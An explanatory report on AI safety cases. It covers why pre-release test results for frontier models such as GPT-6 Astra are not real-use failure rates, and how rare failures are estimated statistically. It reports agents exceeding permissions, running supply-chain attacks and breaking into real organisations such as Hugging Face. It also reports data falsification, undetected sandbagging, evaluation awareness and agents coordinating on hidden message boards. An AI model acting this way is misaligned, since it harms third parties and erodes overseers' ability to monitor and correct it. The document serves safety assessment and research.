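An assessor who wants evidence about the model itself will usually start with the tests that developers and outside evaluators run before release. A test can show that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability, that it rarely misbehaves in the situations the testers chose, or that its safeguards withstood the attacks they tried. None of these results is a failure rate in real use, because the conditions of use differ from those of the tests (evaluation-deployment shift), and the difference can raise or lower the rate.

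### What a test can establish

A model that passes a test has proved that it has the ability tested, unless it remembered the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

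Failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing it, because a model that has the ability may still fail if it runs out of time, has poor tools or holds back. An inability argument like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch therefore needs evidence that the testers drew out everything the model could do.

Testers can measure precisely how often a model does something in one task by repeating the task, but the rate can change with the task's wording. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing.

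### Why a test frequency is not a rate in use

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 tasks that it can't finish without breaking a rule, and it breaks the rule in 200 of them. To estimate from that 20% how often the agent will break the rule in real use, the evaluator has to know how often such tasks arise. If 1 session in 5,000 includes such a task, and the agent follows the rule in all other sessions, it breaks the rule in 1 session in 25,000. If 1 session in 100 does, the same test result implies that it breaks the rule in 1 session in 500.

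Evaluators deliberately choose difficult situations, because a model might handle an enormous number of ordinary ones before it failed. OpenAI built several of its tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Its test of factual accuracy uses only conversations in which users had reported a mistake.

Published results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the rate at which it exceeds its permissions varies with the test. Each row of the table counts some way of exceeding them. The last figure comes from a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The others are from OpenAI's system card.

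| Test | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, very hard hacking tasks | Attacking a forbidden target | 0% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | Misbehaviour that a user would strongly object to | 0.063% |
| AISI, internet explicitly off limits | Attacking outside targets | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, workplace software, default instructions | Any harmful outcome the user didn't want | 3.0% |
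| AISI, internet not mentioned | Attacking outside targets | 12% |
| OpenAI, warnings and access barriers | Working around the barrier | 19% |
| AISI, full simulation published on 28 September | Completing an attack on outside software | 29.2% |

These acts differ in seriousness, and most of the 19% were low-stakes. But someone looking for a single figure for how often Astra oversteps could pick almost anything from zero to nearly a third.

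The coding simulation comes closest to measuring how often the models misbehave in real use, because OpenAI drew the tasks from real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and removed the last turn of each conversation. Astra and Sol each wrote a new last turn, while another model simulated the responses of any tools they used. A monitoring model then graded the severity of their behaviour from 0 to 4, with 3 covering acts such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about 1 in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about 1 in 740.

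OpenAI calls the prevalence of this behaviour "very low" but advises against using it to measure safety among customers, who use the model differently. The comparison with Sol is also weakened because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, though OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise highly destructive acts from the actions alone.

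### Scale of use

An agent handling a billion sessions a year would commit about 630,000 severity-3 acts at Astra's simulated rate. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for acts that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n bound, zero flags in 54,218 tasks rule out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, so the same agent could still commit up to about 55,000 severity-4 acts a year.

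In wide use, many agents also run at the same time and can affect one another. OpenAI tested this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On problems like those in that incident, Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of sampled runs, and Astra did so in under 4%. In another test, OpenAI planted a message board containing improper instructions. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. A test of one agent working alone couldn't have revealed these tendencies. OpenAI says it has noticed contact between agents working for the same user internally, but its measurements still omit this.

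### Tools, instructions and surroundings

The same model can behave very differently under different instructions. In OpenAI's workplace tests, models used email, sales and project software while facing ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of runs. With OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A business that built a product on Sol without the policy would have a much less safe agent than the one in the headline result.

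A harm can also be less likely in real use than a test suggests. Models' success rates on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Yet AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Developers also run many tests with the safeguards around the model turned off, to see what the model does without them.

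### Users who try to misuse the model

People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to take it over with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In another test, Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, gave attackers 15 attempts in each scenario. The attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

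A safeguard that passes a test has only been shown to resist the methods the testers tried in the time they had. AISI reported in December 2025 that it could get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time it needed to find a general method for doing so had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a large improvement, but people outside a laboratory can spend months looking for such a method. In February 2026 AISI published an automated way to find these methods even against the best-defended systems.

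### Ability that a test fails to draw out

Testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes the agent's measured ability. One of AISI's hacking tests shows how much this matters. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

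GPT-6 Astra, the version before it, also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours. An evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded failures in at least half of them, and might have concluded that the model's skill was unreliable. AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities and says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

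The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. No human defenders responded, some protections were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The twelve successes therefore rule out a safety case that says the model can't break into companies, but they don't mean that it would break into every company it attacked.

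A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. A poor score accompanied by innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, though the finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

### Models that recognise a test

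Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Newer figures are higher, although they come from different tests. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

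If models always wrote it down whenever they suspected a test, an assessor could correct for it. For example, if a model mentions the test in half of its runs and behaves perfectly in all of those, its misbehaviour rate in the other half is double the measured rate, which is a modest correction. Correcting is harder when a model recognises the test without writing it down, because the assessor cannot tell which runs to leave out.

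OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness from its coding simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. After OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. OpenAI also asked a model to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Both checks support the simulation, but the first can only remove awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

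A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may be careless in an environment it believes isn't real. An assessor therefore can't assume that this suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is.

### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Several AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real targets during tests in 2026, including some of AISI's own. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would do the same. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a setup in which other language models played every part of the environment, so no action reached a real system. The models being tested had a hard cybersecurity challenge to solve, internet access seemed to be on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed.

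Many scenarios began part-way through a task. The evaluators gave the agent a summary of earlier work instead of running it for hours. Agents rely on similar summaries when a task is too long for their memory. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), such summaries had played a part in AISI's own incident.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack reaches a target by tampering with software that others depend on. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

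The 29.2% figure is an estimate of how often the pre-release model completes such an attack in these scenarios, at maximum reasoning effort and with the filters meant to block hacking switched off. It is not a rate for ordinary use, where such tasks are rare and the filters are on and would probably have stopped much of the behaviour.

AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was correctly certain that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on real systems. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents other models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting against it. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still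 attack a real system.

The comparison between the models is the most awkward result for a safety claim, because the two tests rank them in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test with forbidden targets, Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra never did. (The 48% given for Sol in an earlier section is another figure OpenAI has published for this test.) In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol by more than four to one. Part of that gap may reflect skill, since AISI counted completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. Even so, the OpenAI result alone is no longer enough to justify believing that Astra is "no worse" than Sol at staying within its permissions.

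AISI designed its scenarios around known incidents, and says that nobody yet has a good way to find failures that earlier models never showed.

### What developers conclude from their tests

*Safety overview* (2026), published on the day OpenAI released Astra, summarises the company's case for the launch. The table lists the overview's main conclusions alongside the evidence in the system card and any frequency OpenAI gives.

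| Conclusion about Astra | Evidence | Frequency given |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability | Benchmarks such as ExploitBench | None, since the level concerns ability |
| Resists attempts to bypass its safety training better than Sol | Stored attacks, and attackers that adapt | Success rates under attack |
| Is better aligned than Sol | Tests of obeying restrictions, and the coding simulation | 0.063% of simulated internal tasks, against 0.135% |
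| Behaves better in workplace software | Deliberately confusing tasks | 3.0% of runs, against 8.0% |
| Is harder to monitor than Sol | Tests that tell the model to evade monitors | None for ordinary use |

Most of these conclusions compare Astra with Sol, and they could all be true even if both models were too dangerous to release. That possibility is more serious because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier. None of the conclusions gives a rate of severe harm among customers or sets a limit for it. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

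Critics thought that OpenAI had claimed too much. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, saying that specific misbehaviours falling from a high rate to about zero looked to him like "papering over specific problems". If so, the remaining misbehaviour would appear wherever OpenAI hadn't looked. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument from the coding simulation. It claims that severe flags halved while milder ones were almost exactly as common, but OpenAI's figures show milder flags falling from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

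OpenAI replies that it built several of the tests after training had finished and didn't construct training tasks to match the forbidden-target test. This weakens the objection, because a developer can't easily train a model to pass a test that doesn't exist yet. But AISI's result still fits Greenblatt's reading better than OpenAI's, since Astra passed a test inspired by one incident and often failed a test modelled on similar incidents.

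Outsiders often can't check such conclusions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. A researcher can rerun an ordinary benchmark, but a developer that declares a model low-risk may describe its method only vaguely. The paper's example from Anthropic is Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available, yet key parts of the risk report remain redacted.

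A proposal for papers at one machine-learning conference would have developers share sensitive tests with a confidential panel. If that is impossible, a developer could still mention the result but could not use it to claim that a model falls below a danger threshold. The proposal would not apply to a company's own system cards.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI take their name from an established practice but follow too little of it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI work instead justifies a single release decision on the grounds that testers found no serious problem. The paper compares this with aerospace, where the case for an engine rests on design decisions made throughout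 development and testing is only one step.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. For a frontier model, that argument would have to explain why test results should hold in real use, which raises all the difficulties above.

Defenders can reply that advanced AI is new and that its safety cases are still sketches. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is young but think the older methods would help now. They also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss steps across a system's life cycle, though only briefly.

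Developers have begun to do some of this. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely, the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use, and OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet its new controls. OpenAI adopted much of this approach after the Hugging Face incident. An engineer could reasonably include these steps in a safety case, but the case would be weaker than one for an aircraft engine, because nobody can yet calculate how much a change in training reduces the chance of a severe failure.

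Greenblatt objects instead that safety cases make people reason worse, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that his complaint fits cases written afterwards to approve a decision already made. Engineers in older industries call this practice "paper safety" and have argued about it for years.

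## Estimating rare failures from limited samples

OpenAI's coding simulation covered 54,218 tasks, so a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs would have had about a 0.005% chance of appearing in it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same failure would happen two or three times a day.

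Running more tests improves the estimate only slowly. To estimate a failure rate with a typical error of 10%, a tester needs to see about 100 failures, which in this case would take 100 billion outputs. But language models provide information that cars and reactors don't. A tester can put the same request to a model thousands of times, and anyone with access to its workings can read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Researchers have begun to use this information to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures.

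### Rare requests and rare replies

A model's failure rate in use is the average chance of failure across all the requests it receives. If one request in a million asks for something unusual and the model fails on it half the time, this adds one failure per 2 million requests. An everyday request that makes up half of all use, and on which the model fails once in a million replies, adds the same amount. A tester finds the first kind of failure by trying many different requests, and the second by repeating the everyday request many times.

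Most safety tests use hundreds or thousands of requests and collect one reply to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many harmful replies this method misses by putting 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 replies to each. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%, so two models that look equally safe on single replies can differ when users keep asking.

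### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how bad the worst request will be among many more requests than a developer can test. They start from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that a model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 is useful information. The forecast has four steps:

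1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where the share is the fraction of test queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

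The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives the straight line.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth highest is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The exponent then falls by a third, from 6 for the worst query in 100 to 4 for the worst in 1,000. The table continues the pattern.

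| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Testing one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. If users sent 100,000 such queries, the chance of at least one failure would be about 12%. This is higher than 1 in 60 because many queries are slightly less risky than the worst one, and their risks add up.

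### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Most of the tests measured how likely a model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because the researchers could calculate that probability without sampling replies. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models without assistant training.

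They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medicine, could lead it to misbehave. They generated 100,000 of these prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to the scores of all test queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores.

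| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been far off. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a safety assessor than ones that are too high, because they give false reassurance.

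The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but they excluded substances for which one of the first 100 queries already worked at least half the time.

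### From thousands of queries to billions

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 if they drew repeatedly from the same 100,000. They expect the method to extend to billions, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a little extra distance on such a plot can make a large difference to the forecast. Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a trillion and the highest has 1 in 10 billion. A line through these two points forecasts 1 in 2,200 for the worst of a billion queries. If the highest had been 1 in 30 billion, which could easily happen by chance in another sample, the forecast would be 1 in 44,000. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the particular queries in the test.

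The line also assumes that the worst queries in use are like the worst queries in the test, only more extreme. Suppose that one query in 10 million uses a trick that defeats the safeguards almost every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a query, and the other scores would not reveal the trick. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they point out that attackers adapt to a model. They suggest repeating the forecast during use, with the line refitted as new queries arrive, so that a developer could see how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour.

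### Importance sampling

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by counting failures takes a very large number of replies. With importance sampling, a tester instead draws replies from a substitute model that fails much more often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in a million times. It has two possible harmful replies, A with probability 2 in 10 million and B with probability 8 in 10 million. The substitute gives A 5% of the time and B 20% of the time, so both are 250,000 times as likely as before. Among 1,000 replies from the substitute, the tester finds about 250 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/250,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 replies, or 1 in a million. Estimating this probability with a typical error of 10% would take about 100 million replies with ordinary sampling,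 but takes about 300 with this substitute.

In symbols, if p(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the substitute gives it, the estimate from N replies is

(1/N) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is right on average as long as the substitute can produce every failure that the original can.

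A poor substitute can still give a misleading estimate. Suppose it gives A 25% of the time but B only once in 10,000 replies. In about nine runs out of ten, 1,000 replies will include no B, and the tester will estimate a probability of 2 in 10 million, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining runs, B will usually appear once with a huge weight, and the estimate will be about eight times too high. A tester who gets the low estimate has no sign that B exists. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also warns that weights that look stable within a sample don't establish that the sample covers every route to the failure.

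### What the 2026 studies found

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to their 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. On two models, importance sampling also did as well as or better than ordinary sampling at measuring how often the models flattered users or made things up.

The paper compared its estimates with 10,000 ordinary replies per request, so the rarest failure it could check occurred once in 10,000 replies. Even that check is imprecise, because one failure in 10,000 replies fits any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The paper nevertheless lists much smaller estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion, and it rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model reworded the request without changing its meaning. The higher estimate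 is easy to check by counting failures, but the lower one is too small to confirm that way.

Yang and colleagues measured much rarer failures by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate without having to wait for the failures to happen. Most were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in a short text by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2. They added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step until its first appearance, which gave them accurate reference values for events as rare as 1 in a billion.

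For events in GPT-2 Small's 50-token texts with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Even including the time to build the substitute model, the method took less than 1/800 of the computing time.

The method's efficiency gain over ordinary sampling was smaller for more complicated events. The largest gain was 35-fold for three particular words in a set order and 11-fold for three words in any order. For the most common ordered combination, which appeared about once in 400 texts, the method was about 60 times less efficient than ordinary sampling.

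Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a substitute. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, pauses the model partway through its replies and spends more computation on those that look likely to go wrong. Suppose a tester has 100 half-finished replies, and two look suspicious. She keeps 50 of the other 98 and copies the two suspicious ones until there are 50 of them. The 50 ordinary replies still represent 98% of all replies, and the 50 suspicious ones represent 2%, or 0.04% each. If five of the suspicious replies and none of the ordinary ones turn out harmful, the estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.2%.

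They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for toxic ones. For one opening line, a million ordinary samples gave a probability of 1 in 81,000 that the story would be toxic. Their best version was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its average over 40 runs was within 5% of that estimate. But the spread between runs was larger than the probability, so a single run could give an estimate several times too high or too low. Judging by the spread of its results, Angell and colleagues' method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on the same task. An efficiency gain measured on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

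### Scoring an estimate of almost zero

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error, and common measures fail when the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this problem using three very small models of one, two and four layers. Each model always picks its most likely next token, so only the input is random. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a random input would make the model pick a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Their reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

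Two of the existing methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A measure based on the logarithm of the estimate gives an infinite error in that case, and a measure based on the plain difference hardly penalises it at all. Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that a forecaster can't beat on average by reporting anything except her honest estimate. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

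∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With α at 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. With α at 2, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is almost five times the penalty for one ten times too high.

The choice of α changed which method performed best. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's own method had the smallest error on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α at 2, which penalizes underestimates more, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. The second ranking is probably more relevant to a safety claim, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Calculating the error requires the true probability, so this comparison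 can help a developer choose a method in advance but can't show whether its estimate for a new model is right.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Rarest event checked | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open-weight chat models | Harmful replies | 1 in 10,000, by counting | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
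| Parulekar and Liu | Models of one, two and four layers | One token as the model's top choice | About 1 in a billion, by counting | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Particular words, and profanity | About 1 in a billion, mostly by calculation | More than 800 times cheaper for the rarest single tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | A small story model and two chat models | Toxic stories and harmful replies | 1 in 81,000 in the main test, by counting | About 2 times |

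The checks at 1 in a billion all involve single words and small or old models. For harmful replies from modern chat models, the rarest checked probability is about 1 in 10,000. A developer who used these methods to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10 million would be relying on them for failures about a thousand times rarer than any checked in those models. A high estimate is more useful than a low one, because importance sampling produces examples of the failure that the developer can examine and try to fix. A low estimate might justify a more favourable prior in conservative Bayesian inference, but it isn't a measured rate.

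### What the estimates assume

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, a developer must know which requests it will receive, whichever method they choose. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and the importance-sampling studies mostly estimate the chance of failure for one request at a time. A developer can draw test queries from its logs, as OpenAI did for its coding simulation, but logs contain only past users' requests. Estimates can be very sensitive to the exact request, as in the Phi-4 example, where rewording one request changed the estimate by a factor of 300 million.

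The tester also has to specify the failure and recognise it reliably. Angell and colleagues use a language model as a judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Importance sampling can greatly magnify those mistakes. In the earlier example with the good substitute, 750 of the 1,000 replies are harmless, and each has a weight of about 1.3. If the judge mistakes one of them for a harmful reply, the estimate rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 750. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, the estimate will be too low, and more samples won't correct it.

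Most of the methods require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues both need the model's weights. Liu and colleagues have a version that works without internal access, but its errors on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 32% to 61%, compared with 14% to 26% for the full version. An outside assessor would therefore often have to rely on the developer's own estimate of how rarely its model fails.

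### Agents and harms that nobody has described

The failures that matter most for safety claims about agents take many steps. Yang and colleagues give examples such as an agent that deletes a company's database, but the texts in their tests are only 10 to 50 tokens long. Angell and colleagues leave long conversations, and models that reason before they answer, to future work. Jones and colleagues tested for misaligned actions only with multiple-choice questions, and they note that a model's answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. None of these papers tests an agent on a long task.

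Long tasks are difficult for importance sampling because the weight of a whole output is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the substitute's probability for each token differs from the original model's by 0.1%, always in the same direction, the weight changes by 5% over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. A few sessions could then dominate the estimate. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't have this problem, since every token comes from the original model. But copying a half-finished session also means copying the agent's files, open programs and unfinished exchanges with other systems.

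An agent can also cause the same harm in many ways. To find rare failures, Yang and colleagues train the substitute with a search signal, such as the probability of a delete command. They warn that the substitute may almost never produce kinds of failure that the signal misses. For example, an agent might destroy a database by overwriting it or by cancelling the account that pays for its storage, and an estimate based on delete commands could leave out both.

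These difficulties become much worse for a harm that nobody has described, because every formula above requires a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure. Developers can broaden the rule by defining failures by their results, such as any data loss the user didn't approve, instead of listing the methods that cause them. This would catch some unforeseen behaviour if the judge could recognise the result.

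Liu and colleagues' method offers some help when people recognise a harm only after testing ends. Its samples come from the original model, so a developer can apply a new definition of failure to the saved samples. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, the probability rose from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. Most versions of their method estimated the new probability from the old samples to within about 2%, but the two methods that rely on a substitute model gave less than half of it. The broader definition only added milder content of the same kind. If the newly recognised harm were quite different, and as rare as one reply in a billion, the saved samples would probably contain no case of it.

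## Incidents and near misses as operating data

In July 2026, developers began searching the saved records of their own agents' work for harms nobody had looked for. Until then, assessors had almost no serious failures of frontier models to count. By late September, they knew of several break-ins at real organisations, all by agents that developers or evaluators were running themselves. These cases begin an operating record for the testing of AI agents, but they provide much less evidence about agents that customers use.

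### The break-ins of 2026

The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI described it in a technical report in August. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Some agents found a flaw in a shared internal service and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for other systems and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

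Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

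OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own hacking tests. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that agents broke into three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. The three models behaved differently:

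- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and in all four it continued after its written reasoning had identified the company's systems as real.
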